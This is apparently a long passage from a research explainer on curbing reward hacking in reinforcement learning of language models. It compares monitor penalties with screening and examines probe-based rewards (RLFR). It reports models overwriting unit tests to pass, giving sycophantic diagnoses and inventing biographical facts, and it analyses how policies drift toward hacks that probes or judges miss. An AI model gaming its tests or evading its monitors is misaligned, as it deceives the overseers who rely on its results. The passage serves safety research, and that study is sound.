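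A false negative in this group has the same effect under either method, since the missed hack gets +1. The methods differ when a group contains several hacks and the monitor catches only some of them. Suppose there are two hacks and two honest failures, and the monitor catches one hack. Screening leaves the other with an advantage of +1.41 and nothing to offset it. A penalty of 6 gives the missed hack +1.41 and the caught one −1.41, so the two pushes on hacking cancel. With better recall, the penalty would make the overall push negative. Screening can slow the growth of hacking, but it can't make the overall push negative when a hack earns the maximum reward, because any hack that remains is rewarded at least as well as everything else in the group.

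False positives usually do more harm under a penalty. If the monitor flags the honest pass and misses the hack, screening discards the group's only good answer, but a penalty also pushes the policy away from it. Flagging an honest failure can do harm too. In the last row of the table, the penalty lowers failure A's reward to −2.5, so failure A takes all of the downward push and the hack's advantage rises to 0.

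Screening also shrinks the batch. If the policy solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 56 percent chance of containing at least one pass. That chance falls to 34 percent if screening removes half of them at random. A group with neither a pass nor a hack that the screen missed provides almost no training signal.

Discarding flagged rollouts shrinks the batch, so any missed hacks make up more of the update. If 90 percent of 256 rollouts are hacks and the monitor correctly classifies 90 percent of each kind, about 23 hacks and 23 honest rollouts remain, and most of the honest ones may have failed the task.

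### The December 2025 benchmark

Wong and colleagues first compared the two methods in *Steering RL Training*, their benchmark of December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with three random seeds for each method. As in Wu and Tang's experiments, a passing answer earned a reward of 3.5 and a failing one usually earned 0.5. Each prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the answer, but not that the model could overwrite it.

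Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. Without intervention, hacking became common after about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in about 79 percent of their test answers. Another 14 percent solved the problem correctly but also rewrote the tests. The benchmark doesn't count these as hacks, because a hack must pass its own tests and fail the real ones.

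The researchers used each monitor once to give flagged rollouts a penalty of 3 and once to screen them out. The ground-truth monitor ran the real tests, the probe was a logistic probe trained on coding problems from outside the training set, and the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5. A run counted as lost if hacks came to outnumber correct answers during training.

| Monitor | As a penalty | As screening |
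|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking, no runs lost | One of three runs lost |
| Judge | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs lost |

The judge was about 50 percent accurate, but its penalty worked better than that suggests because it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of hacks. Its errors were mostly false positives, which didn't let hacking take over, but the models learned noticeably less about solving the problems.

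With the ground-truth monitor, both methods produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. For monitors of equal accuracy, screening kept the solve rate an estimated 2.3 percentage points higher than the penalty did (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This fits the arithmetic above, in which penalising a wrongly flagged honest answer trains the model against it, while screening only removes it from training.

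The evidence that the penalty prevents hacking better than screening is weaker than it looks in the table. Across five monitors with three seeds each, including two simulated monitors described below, 4 of 15 screening runs ended with more than 20 percent hacking, compared with 1 of 15 penalty runs. If the methods were equally reliable, a gap at least this large in the penalty's favour would arise about 16 percent of the time.

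### Why perfect screening let hacking return

The 0.9 percent under ground-truth screening arose even though no hack entered an update, because the benchmark doesn't count an answer as a hack if it rewrites the tests but also solves the problem. Such an answer stays in the group and receives the full 3.5, so the update reinforces its rewritten tests along with its solution.

Suppose a group contains an honest pass, a correct answer that also rewrites the tests, a hack and an honest failure. Screening removes the hack and leaves the other three with advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, so rewriting the tests is only reinforced, with an advantage of +0.71. With a penalty of 3, the hack stays in the group and the four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, in the same order. The correct answer's +1 for rewriting the tests then cancels the hack's −1.

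Once the policy rewrites the tests on problems it can solve, it will probably also hack some problems it can't solve by rewriting their tests. Screening discards those hacks, but the policy still rewrites tests more and more often. In the benchmark, attempted hacks increased even though the monitor removed every successful one.

The problem became much more serious with longer training. When Wong and colleagues (2026) repeated ground-truth screening with ten seeds and 400 steps, hacking broke out in four of the ten runs. In one example they show, answers that rewrote the tests without meeting the definition of a hack eventually made up most of the unscreened batch. A screening monitor should therefore flag the behaviour that leads to hacking, in this case any attempt to rewrite the tests, even when the answer is correct.

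Discarding examples can work well when the model would have learned the behaviour outside reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first learned to hack from examples in its supervised fine-tuning set. When the researchers removed those examples before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning. Unlike a fixed fine-tuning set, a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing new near-hacks that a filter may miss.

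### The probe that beat a more accurate monitor

The benchmark also included simulated monitors, made by randomly flipping the true label in 10 or 30 percent of cases. When the monitor with 90 percent accuracy was used as a penalty, training runs ended with 15 percent hacking on average, and one run was lost. Runs that used the probe as a penalty ended with no hacking and none were lost, even though the probe was only about 80 percent accurate during those runs.

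Luck could explain this difference. The 15 percent average appears to come mostly from the one failed run, so the comparison is between one failure in three runs and none in three. If every run with either monitor had a one-in-three chance of failing, there would be a 30 percent chance that all three probe runs succeeded.

The accuracy figures also reflect different mistakes. Each run produced 51,200 rollouts, and no run with the probe penalty contained more than three hacks, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been honest rollouts that it flagged. This means it flagged about one in five honest rollouts. The simulated monitor flagged only one in ten, but it also missed one in ten hacks. The probe may therefore have been the better monitor for preventing hacking, despite its lower accuracy.

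In the simulated monitor's lost run, a few hacks escaped the penalty at around step 50, and by about step 100 hacks made up a fifth of the rollouts. The monitor still caught 90 percent of hacks at that point. Those earned 0.5 and the rest earned 3.5, for an average of 0.8. An honest failure that the monitor didn't flag earned 0.5, so the update favoured hacking over failing honestly.

Another possible explanation is that the probe's errors follow a pattern, while the simulated errors are random. A monitor with these random errors misses a tenth of every kind of hack, so any hack that the policy repeats will eventually receive the full reward. A probe gives similar rollouts similar scores. If it catches the first hacks a policy tries, it will probably catch the next few, and none of them will be reinforced. But if it misses one kind of hack, it will tend to keep missing it, and the policy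 can learn to use it.

The benchmark paper suggests that the probe may detect precursors, which are features of a rollout that tend to appear before the policy starts to hack. If so, penalising the probe's false positives would help by discouraging hacking early. Attempted hacks were very rare in the probe's penalty runs (at most ten in any run), which is compatible with this idea. But the ground-truth penalty kept hacking near zero without flagging any precursors, so precursor detection isn't needed to explain the result.

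Further experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Matching the error rates.** A simulated monitor could flag nearly every hack and a random 20 percent of honest rollouts. If it also prevented hacking over many seeds, the probe's high recall would be enough to explain its success.
- **Shuffling the false positives.** Researchers could leave the probe's flags on hacks alone and move its other flags at random among the honest rollouts in each group. If hacking returned, the choice of honest rollouts must have mattered, as the precursor explanation predicts.
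- **Looking for precursors directly.** In runs without intervention, researchers could score rollouts from before the first hack and test whether high scores predict which problems the policy hacks first.

The 2026 paper reversed the odd result. With ten seeds, simulated monitors that were 70 and 90 percent accurate matched or outperformed a probe and a judge that were at least as accurate. Wong and colleagues conclude that random errors are safer because they have no pattern for the policy to exploit.

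But this was a different probe, the one trained on general examples of deception, which caught only 51 percent of hacks on coding problems. The coding probe described earlier, which was trained on policies' own hacks, kept hacking low with all ten seeds, though on somewhat easier problems. The 2025 result is therefore probably due to the probe's high recall in its own environment, and neither paper gives good evidence that the probe was detecting precursors.

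### Three environments and ten seeds

The 2026 paper tests whether using a monitor better can fix its weaknesses. Each condition has ten seeds. The coding environment is close to the 2025 version, but the runs last 400 steps. Without intervention, all ten runs on the standard problems ended in hacking.

The naive approach in this environment was to apply a penalty of 3 whenever the deception probe or the judge, Qwen3-235B, flagged a rollout. The models still hacked in most runs. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. In both cases, the policies moved towards answers that the monitor was worse at classifying. With the probe, they first shifted to hacks it had missed from the beginning, and their representations drifted only later.

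In the medical environment, the policy answers patients' questions. Each question ends with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The policy gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, so it can hack the reward by being sycophantic.

In the biography environment, the policy writes a paragraph about a historical figure and earns reward for correctness, quality and detail. The detail score counts double and rises with the number of factual claims, up to 15, whether or not they are true. The policy learns to invent facts, although adding true ones could also earn it more reward. Without intervention, its average detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims supported by a reference text fell from 23 to 11 percent.

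For these two environments, Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned from the coding environment. They lowered the monitor's threshold to raise recall, replaced some of the hardest prompts with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. For the probes, they also switched from penalties to screening. The table gives the change in hacking relative to no intervention, in percentage points.

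| Monitor | Naive version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

#### Medical answers

The improved medical probe reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and performance fell by only 1.2 points. The underlying probe was poor, with an AUROC of 0.65 on answers from this environment. At a strict threshold, it flagged 18 percent of sycophantic answers and 10 percent of honest ones. At the lower threshold, it flagged 75 percent and 48 percent. Screening at this threshold would discard almost half of the honest answers, but an honest answer would still be about twice as likely as a sycophantic one to remain in the update.

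This may have worked because a sycophantic answer earns a reward of 0.5, while a correct diagnosis earns 1. On the standard prompts, the untrained model is right about 25 percent of the time. If another 25 percent of its answers were sycophantic and the rest earned nothing, the mean reward would be 0.375, so sycophantic answers would be above average. On the easier prompts, the model starts at about 56 percent correct, so the mean is above 0.5 and sycophantic answers get a negative advantage even if the monitor misses them. Easier prompts would not have this effect in the coding environment, because a hack there earns as much as an honest pass.

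The 22.4-point reduction is probably due partly to the easier prompts, not just the probe. Wong and colleagues tested the changes separately and found that each one added to the reduction.

#### Biographies and the fall in recall

The biography probe's recall fell from 68 to about 30 percent during training. Wong and colleagues describe the 68 percent as recall on the training dataset, but their appendix gives the same figure for held-out biographies, along with a false-positive rate of 32 percent. By the time the policy was hacking, the probe therefore flagged invented biographies about as often as it had flagged honest ones before training, so screening with such a probe discards rollouts almost at random.

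The probe was trained on an existing dataset of hallucinations rather than on this policy's inventions, and its AUROC on biographies was only 0.68 from the start. A probe trained on biographies from policies that had already learned to hack reached 0.92, though on just 93 test examples, and Wong and colleagues didn't use it during training. The judge's large advantage in this environment was therefore over a weak probe, so it doesn't show that activations are unsuitable for detecting invented facts.

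The best judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points but didn't restore all the lost accuracy. The reference text supported 32 percent of the claims in biographies written by policies trained with this judge, compared with 49 percent after training with the intended reward. A biography counts as a hack only if fewer than 20 percent of its claims are supported and its detail score is above 0.7, so a policy can stop hacking by this definition and still write many false statements.

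#### How the claims changed

The claims became more cautious in successive versions of this work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which covers the coding and medical environments, reports that the best methods matched loophole-free performance without a significant increase in hacking. A conference abstract by Wong and colleagues then reported reductions across seeds "from 70-100% to 0%" in the medical and biography environments. The full paper instead reports that hacking returned to pre-training levels under some interventions, and it concludes that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance. The improved medical judge came closest to doing so.

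### Choosing a penalty, a threshold and a screening rate

#### Penalty size

A penalty needs to make hacking earn less, on average, than an honest attempt. In the coding environment, let s be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, q the monitor's recall, f its false-positive rate and P the penalty. If every answer compiles and every hack fools the tests, the average rewards are:

- hack: 3.5 − qP
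- honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − fP

Hacking earns less when

P > 3(1 − s) / (q − f)

The table applies this to a success rate of 20 percent, which is Qwen3-4B's starting rate on the standard coding problems. The three probe rows use the deception probe's measured error rates in the coding environment.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 3.0 |
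| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 6.0 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 19.7 |
| Probe, default threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 5.8 |
| Probe, low threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 5.0 |

On this estimate, the naive probe's penalty of 3 was about half the size it needed to be. Wong and colleagues also tried penalties of 1.5 and 6. The smallest penalties and the strictest thresholds didn't reduce hacking, and the policies learned the hack without first having to evade the monitor. More generally, hacking was less common when the penalty was larger relative to the other rewards early in training (r = −0.65).

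The results in *Countdown-Code* also support larger penalties. As the flat penalty increased, the hacking rate on coding problems from outside the training environment fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on LeetCode.

A penalty can also be too large. Wong and colleagues tested a progressive version, which subtracts an amount proportional to the monitor's score and so lowers the reward of nearly every rollout. In 40 percent of runs at the largest penalty size, the policy stopped giving correct answers and produced worthless ones that the monitor didn't flag. Once most answers in a group have negative rewards, an empty answer worth 0 has a positive advantage. These results favour a fixed deduction above a threshold, just large enough to satisfy the inequality with some margin.

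Easier problems require a smaller penalty. At the 49 percent success rate of the paper's easy problems, the default probe would need a penalty of about 3.7 instead of 5.8. This fits the finding that hacking was less common on easier problems, with or without a monitor. Without a monitor, the model hacked in 60 percent of runs on the easy set and in all runs on the hard set.

The inequality only describes averages. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a problem the policy never solves requires a penalty of 3/(q − f), or about 7.2 for the default probe. Recall can also fall during training, as it did for biographies, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small.

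#### Threshold

Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false positives from these weak probes to get higher recall. Lowering the threshold was one of the changes that helped in the medical environment, and it was essential for the biography judge.

With a penalty, the harm from a low threshold is harder to see, because the run can look successful while the probe becomes much less useful for catching later hacks. In one coding run, the probe flagged about 60 percent of rollouts at first. The policy never started hacking, so all of these flags were false positives. Over 400 steps the flags almost disappeared, partly because the policy's activations had shifted away from what the probe detects. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on hacks from earlier runs, its recall had fallen from 89 to 48 percent.

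No such shift in activations appeared when probes were used for screening, so a low threshold is probably safer there. However, screening didn't stop policies from moving towards hacks that the probe already missed. With judges, screening was no better than a penalty, and the choice of judge mattered more. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen3-235B, although the two judges had performed similarly before training.

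#### Screening rate

No single screening rate is safe in every environment. In one of the 2025 runs with probe screening, the monitor came to discard more than half of all rollouts, and the hacks it missed soon dominated the updates. The improved medical probe had a very high false-positive rate, but in that environment a correct answer received twice the reward of a hack.

When hacks earn the maximum reward, the more useful number is the share of hacks among the high-reward rollouts that remain after screening. If a batch keeps ten missed hacks and five honest passes, most of its positive advantages reinforce hacking, however many rollouts the monitor discarded. Labelling a small random sample of the remaining high-reward rollouts would estimate this share. If the share rises, training would need a penalty or a better monitor. Refilling the batch with new rollouts won't help, because they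 will contain missed hacks in the same proportion.

Another option is to penalise rollouts with very high scores, where false positives are rarer, and discard those with intermediate scores. This would discourage obvious hacks without penalising every doubtful answer. Wong and colleagues tested the two methods separately, so it is unclear whether combining them works better.

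## Rewarding a wanted behaviour with a probe

In the methods described so far, the policy learns what to do from another reward, such as the one for passing the tests, and the probe only adds a correction. That probe needs to be accurate mainly around one threshold, but a probe that supplies the main reward has to rank rollouts across its whole range. Suppose a probe gives every terrible answer a score below 0.1 and every other answer a random score between 0.5 and 1. It would perfectly screen out terrible answers, but as the only reward, it would also train the policy towards whichever acceptable answers happened to score highest.

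The size of the scores can matter too. A probe is calibrated if its scores match how often the behaviour occurs, so about 80 of every 100 answers that score 0.8 should show it. AUROC doesn't test this because it depends only on ranking. Halving all of a calibrated probe's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged, but answers that now score 0.4 still show the behaviour about 80 percent of the time.

Standard GRPO keeps some of the probe's calibration errors from affecting the updates, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Two rollouts with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, the advantages are ±0.01 for the first pair and ±0.4 for the second. The probe's confidence then determines how strongly the policy learns from each comparison, and if the probe is overconfident, the policy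 learns too much from its guesses.

### Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes in this way to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). Checking a claim usually takes a web search, which is too expensive to repeat for millions of rollouts. So they ran a large set of checks once, trained probes to predict the results, and used the probes' predictions as the reward.

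The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The questions came from LongFact++, a collection of about 20,000 prompts for long factual answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law.

#### Labels and probes

The untrained Gemma wrote four answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model, listed the checkable claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. It checked every claim twice, and Prasad and colleagues kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, 65.5 percent were supported, 22.9 percent were not, and the rest were undecided.

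Prasad and colleagues then trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

| Probe | What it predicts | Source of its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Gemini's lists of claims |
| Classification | Whether a claim is false | Gemini's web checks |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes a false claim | 489,260 corrections graded by Gemini |
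| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim | 138,498 retractions graded by Gemini |

These probes are more complex than a single direction. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the others are attention probes. On validation data, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

#### Repairing a claim

When the classification probe scores a claim at 0.7 or higher, the policy receives a new prompt in which a student wrote the answer and a grader flagged the claim. The policy then writes a short continuation that keeps, retracts or corrects the claim. Prasad and colleagues call this continuation an intervention, though "repair" is a plainer name.

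Untrained Gemma handled false claims poorly. Given 1.14 million of them, it kept 39.5 percent, tried to correct 47.7 percent and retracted 12.8 percent. Only 14.7 percent of its attempted corrections fixed the error, although 69.4 percent of its retractions were sound.

In RLFR, each rollout is a repair averaging about 180 tokens, not the long answer that contains the claim. Each group contains 32 repairs of the same claim. The current policy probably generates them, as described in the method section, although an appendix lists the untrained model as their source. During training, all four probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

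#### Assembling the reward

The frozen Gemma also acts as a judge of form. It decides whether each repair is readable and specific, and whether it does what the policy said it would do. The reward then follows these rules:

| Repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, wrongly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, mentions the grading, or doesn't match the declared action | 0 |
| Correction | Probability of a fix, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 |
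| Correction that fails a stricter test of specificity | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Retraction | 0.65 × (probability of a sound retraction − λ), with the bracket limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 |

Retracting is easier than correcting, so a policy rewarded equally for both would probably learn to retract everything. The factor of 0.65 lowers the reward for retractions, and λ adjusts that reward during training. λ starts at 0 and changes at each step by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4). If 70 percent of repairs are retractions, for example, λ rises by 0.06.

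Calibration matters here because two different probes score repairs that compete in the same group. With λ at 0, a retraction that is 90 percent likely to be sound gets a reward of 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.59. A correction should get a higher reward only if it is more than about 59 percent likely to be right. If the correction probe gave 0.7 to corrections that are right 40 percent of the time, the policy would learn to guess at a replacement when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The algorithm also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of each group, so the gaps between scores within a group keep their relative size.

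The policy strongly favoured retraction early in training. Of the false claims that the probes caught, it soundly retracted 50 percent and fixed under 3 percent after 60 steps. By step 96, it retracted 21 percent and fixed 10 percent. At the end of training, after 360 steps, it retracted 36 percent and fixed 17 percent.

The rules should reward keeping a true claim, but they list no reward for keeping any claim. Before training, Gemma kept 29 to 44 percent of the true claims that the classification probe wrongly flagged, and after training it kept almost none. The reward probes couldn't have prevented this, because their training data contained only repairs of false claims.

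### Where the 58 percent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces hallucinations by 58 percent on 999 held-out questions, with Gemini again checking the claims. That reduction is for the whole system, in which probes monitor the trained policy as it writes and insert its repairs into the answer. The table below uses their full results to break down the reduction. The adjusted count subtracts false claims that a repair fixed or correctly retracted, and adds one for each true claim that a repair disputed. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

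| System | False claims per answer | Adjusted count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no repairs | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Trained, no repairs | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Untrained, repairs inserted | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained, repairs inserted | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained, best of 32 repairs inserted | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 percent into three parts. The trained policy makes 10 percent fewer false claims when it writes without help. Another 35 points come from the effect of inserted repairs on the rest of the answer. A repair can stop the policy from building on an early mistake, and it may also make the policy more careful. The remaining 13 points come from the repairs themselves, after subtracting the harm to true claims.

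Comparing systems that all insert repairs is a better way to judge the probe as a reward. Untrained Gemma achieves 31 percent with the same probes and prompts. Reinforcement learning adds about 25 points, and choosing the best of 32 repairs adds a little over one. So more than half of the headline figure comes from monitoring and inserting repairs, which needs no reinforcement learning.

The 10 percent reduction is small but interesting, because the policy learned to make fewer false claims in ordinary answers even though only repairs were directly rewarded. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so the reduction didn't come from saying less. Learning to retract claims wasn't enough to produce it either, because at step 60 the policy already retracted half of the false claims that the probes caught but still made as many false claims as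 the untrained model.

As a baseline, Prasad and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemma on the repairs they had collected for the reward probes, apparently only the successful ones, judging by the number of training steps. This reduced hallucinations by 39 percent with repairs inserted, but didn't improve the model's unaided answers. They evaluated only one seed, but reinforcement learning did about 17 points better, which suggests that it added something beyond the labelled examples.

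#### Choosing among samples with the same probes

The reward probes can also select repairs at test time. The policy writes several repairs of a flagged claim, and a majority vote decides whether to correct, retract or keep the claim. The system then uses the highest-scoring repair of the winning kind. Untrained Gemma successfully repaired 17 percent of the false claims the probes caught with one sample per claim, and 34 percent when the system chose from 256 samples.

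When Gemma instead graded its own repairs in text, on a scale of 1 to 10, choosing from 256 samples reached only 22 percent. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues also trained a policy on these written grades, and it hallucinated more than before. They conclude that Gemma's activations contain a ranking of the repairs that the model can't express in text.

However, the comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on more than 600,000 repairs that Gemini had graded using web search, while the judge was only given a prompt. Fine-tuning Gemma to give written grades on the same data would show whether reading activations has an advantage or whether most of the difference comes from Gemini's labels.

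### Side effects and cost

The trained policy scored about the same as the original on most standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 83.8 | 83.6 |

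Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, describes this as no degradation in its announcement, *Features as Rewards*. That is too generous about MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is unlikely to be sampling error, though a change in how the policy formats its answers could explain it. The maths results are also hard to interpret. Google reports 83.8 for this model on MATH, so a measured score of 23.3 suggests the test program missed many correct answers.

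Gemini showed no clear preference between answers from the two models, choosing the trained policy's in 50.9 percent of 999 pairs. These comparisons didn't include inserted repairs, which can cause problems. In one answer about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy wrongly retracted a sentence about federal agents investigating the company and wrote that it wasn't familiar with any case of that name. It then kept discussing the case and withdrawing what it had just written. About 3 percent of answers with inserted repairs went wrong in a similar way.

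RLFR's low cost is easier to establish. Each training step scored 32,768 repairs. Having Gemini score them using web search, at $35 per thousand searches, would have cost at least $344,064 over 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for those steps, about 90 times less.

The factor of 90 leaves out the cost of labelling data for the probes. Grading the roughly 660,000 repairs used for the two reward probes, with one search each, would have cost about $23,000 at the same price. Including this reduces the saving for a single run to a factor of about 13. Later runs could reuse the probes, so the factor of 90 is a fair estimate for those.

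### Estimates of success inside the model

RLFR is more plausible if models already represent how likely they are to succeed. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found evidence that they do. They trained a probe on the activation at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe predicted about as well after they removed its least important inputs and kept less than 1 percent of the activation's coordinates, which they call value neurons.

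Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these coordinates. Setting the top 1 percent to zero in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its accuracy on maths problems from 75.2 to 20.3 percent, averaged over four layers tried one at a time. Zeroing random coordinates left it at 74.6 percent. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen coordinates may just have unusually large values, in which case zeroing them could do damage whatever they represent.

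A prediction made at the end of the question would be useless as a reward in GRPO, because it is the same for every rollout in a group and cancels out. Predictions made at the end of the answer could differ within a group, and Xu and colleagues report AUROCs mostly above 0.8 for these. Some of that accuracy may come from telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help within a group because every rollout answers the same question.

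A second set of coordinates, which Xu and colleagues call dopamine neurons, is better suited to use as a reward because it predicts how much each paragraph changes the chance of success. If the model would finish correctly 40 percent of the time from the start of a paragraph and 80 percent of the time from its end, the target for that paragraph is about +0.4. Xu and colleagues used the predictions to guide a search among possible answers but didn't train a policy on them.

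These findings support the general idea that activations carry information about success before anyone grades the answer. They offer less support for RLFR's use of that information on factual claims. Zeroing the value neurons in one layer cut maths accuracy by 38 points, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by only +3.6 and −3.0 points. When Gemma's probes are used to judge a biography, the signal they detect may have little to do with these neurons.

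### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

RLFR became controversial because it trains a model on the output of a probe, and people also want to use probes for monitoring. A probe detects a behaviour through a pattern in the activations that usually accompanies it. Once the probe supplies the reward, training reinforces anything that raises its score, including text that has the pattern without the behaviour. With enough training, the policy may learn to produce such text. The probe would then be useless as a reward and as a monitor, but its high scores would make the training look successful.

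The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with two of Goodfire's founders, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, connects this worry to OpenAI's experiments on obfuscated reward hacking, in which models learned to hide bad behaviour from a monitor. Balsam and McGrath agreed that their techniques are immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today, but argued that researchers should still explore them because AI is advancing so fast. Other safety researchers have defended the work as a normal subject for research.

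Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because it offers customers a platform for using interpretability to design and monitor models. In February 2026, it announced a $150 million funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion on the same day it published McGrath's essay on the subject. Everyone who wrote the RLFR paper works at Goodfire, and there is no known independent replication.

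#### Goodfire's reply

In his Goodfire essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath accepts that naive versions of the idea fail, because the policy learns to fool the probe if the optimiser can adjust the policy's activations directly to satisfy it. He gives three reasons to think RLFR is different: the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, they kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and they could still detect hallucinations when run on the trained policy. He suggests training with one set of interpretability methods and testing with another, so that the second set stays trustworthy for evaluation.

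#### What freezing prevents

Running the probes on the frozen copy protects against the representation drift that Wong and colleagues saw with probes that read the current policy. The announcement says that the policy can't learn activations that fool the probes because no gradient flows through the frozen copy, but no gradient flows through the reward in ordinary GRPO either.

Scoring with a frozen copy doesn't stop the policy from finding text that the copy scores too highly. For instance, a correction might score well because it sounds specific and confident. Many of RLFR's repairs begin with "actually, let me check that", although the policy has no way to look anything up.

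The best evidence against serious gaming of the probes is that Gemini, which the policy never trained against directly, judged 52 percent of the caught claims successfully repaired after training, up from 17 percent before. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the probes, this figure should have stayed low while the reward rose.

But Gemini isn't fully independent, because it also supplied the labels for the probes. If it tends to accept confident but wrong corrections, the probes will learn to reward them, and Gemini will accept them again in the final test. Prasad and colleagues manually checked more than 500 random examples of Gemini's work against their own searches, but they don't report how often they agreed with it, so we can't tell how large this problem could be.

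#### Whether the probes survived

The classification and localisation probes together caught 62 percent of false claims before training and 61 percent after, even though the second test used the trained policy's activations. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it is an easy test of the objection, because RLFR never rewarded the policy for changing these probes' output and used them only to select which claims the policy had to repair.

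The reward probes are harder to keep accurate, since the policy was trained to score well on them. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 repairs from the trained policy, applying them to the internal representations of either the frozen copy or the policy itself. The success rate was 55.5 percent with the frozen copy and 55.3 percent with the policy, and they conclude that the probes still rank repairs correctly.

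Choosing among 32 repairs instead of taking one raised the success rate from 17 to 31 percent before training, but only from 52 to 55 percent after it. The gain may have shrunk because the trained policy's repairs had become more alike, or because the policy had learned to write bad repairs that score as well as good ones. Running the probes on a different copy of the model can't rule out the second explanation, because both copies might overrate the same text. It could be tested by measuring the reward probes' AUROC on labelled repairs from the trained policy.

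#### How hard the policy pushed

Training lasted 360 steps and covered about 11.8 million repairs, or roughly 2 billion tokens, which fits McGrath's description. However, a penalty for drifting from a reference model kept the policy fairly close to the original, and the two models' next-token predictions on ordinary answers remained very similar. Probes made for the original model are likely to work on a policy that has changed so little, but a longer run or a weaker penalty could give a different result. The share of claims the policy fixed was still rising at step 360, so the experiment didn't reach a point where more reward stopped bringing better repairs. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might change the outcome.

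McGrath's proposal to separate training tools from testing tools is sensible, but RLFR is only a partial example of it. The monitoring probes and the reward probes read the same two layers and were trained using the same grader, so they could make the same mistakes. Gemini's web search was the stronger check, and it works because the claims are about public facts. We would have no equivalent source for checking a probe that rewarded honesty about a model's own intentions, and safety researchers most want a probe they can still trust after training for behaviours like that one.

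## Applying the direction to sampling, gradients or the reward model

A penalty or reward can only act on answers that the policy writes. Suppose a sycophantic policy corrects a user's mistake in only 1 of every 1,000 answers. A group of 16 rollouts then has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6 percent, of containing at least one correction. In the other groups, a probe that rewards independence can only rank sycophantic answers against one another, and GRPO reinforces whichever scores highest. If the policy corrected the user in 1 of every 5 answers, 97 percent of groups would contain a correction to learn from.

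Adding a direction to the policy's activations during sampling can raise that rate. After sampling, directions can also help filter the gradient or edit the reward model.

### Steering some of the rollouts

*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for Vector-Steered Policy Optimization, produces training data by adding a direction, the same operation the steering test uses to check what a direction does. The policy first answers 200 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites each answer in two opposite ways, such as for an expert and for a beginner. The vector v is the difference between the means of the two sets, scaled to length 1.

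During training, the policy answers each prompt at several strengths β, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, with βv added to the activations at one layer. Each rollout's reward is

r = r₀ + αβ

where r₀ is the reward for the task and α sets how much the behaviour counts. If a correct answer earns 1 and α is also 1, a group might look like this:

| β | Correct | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
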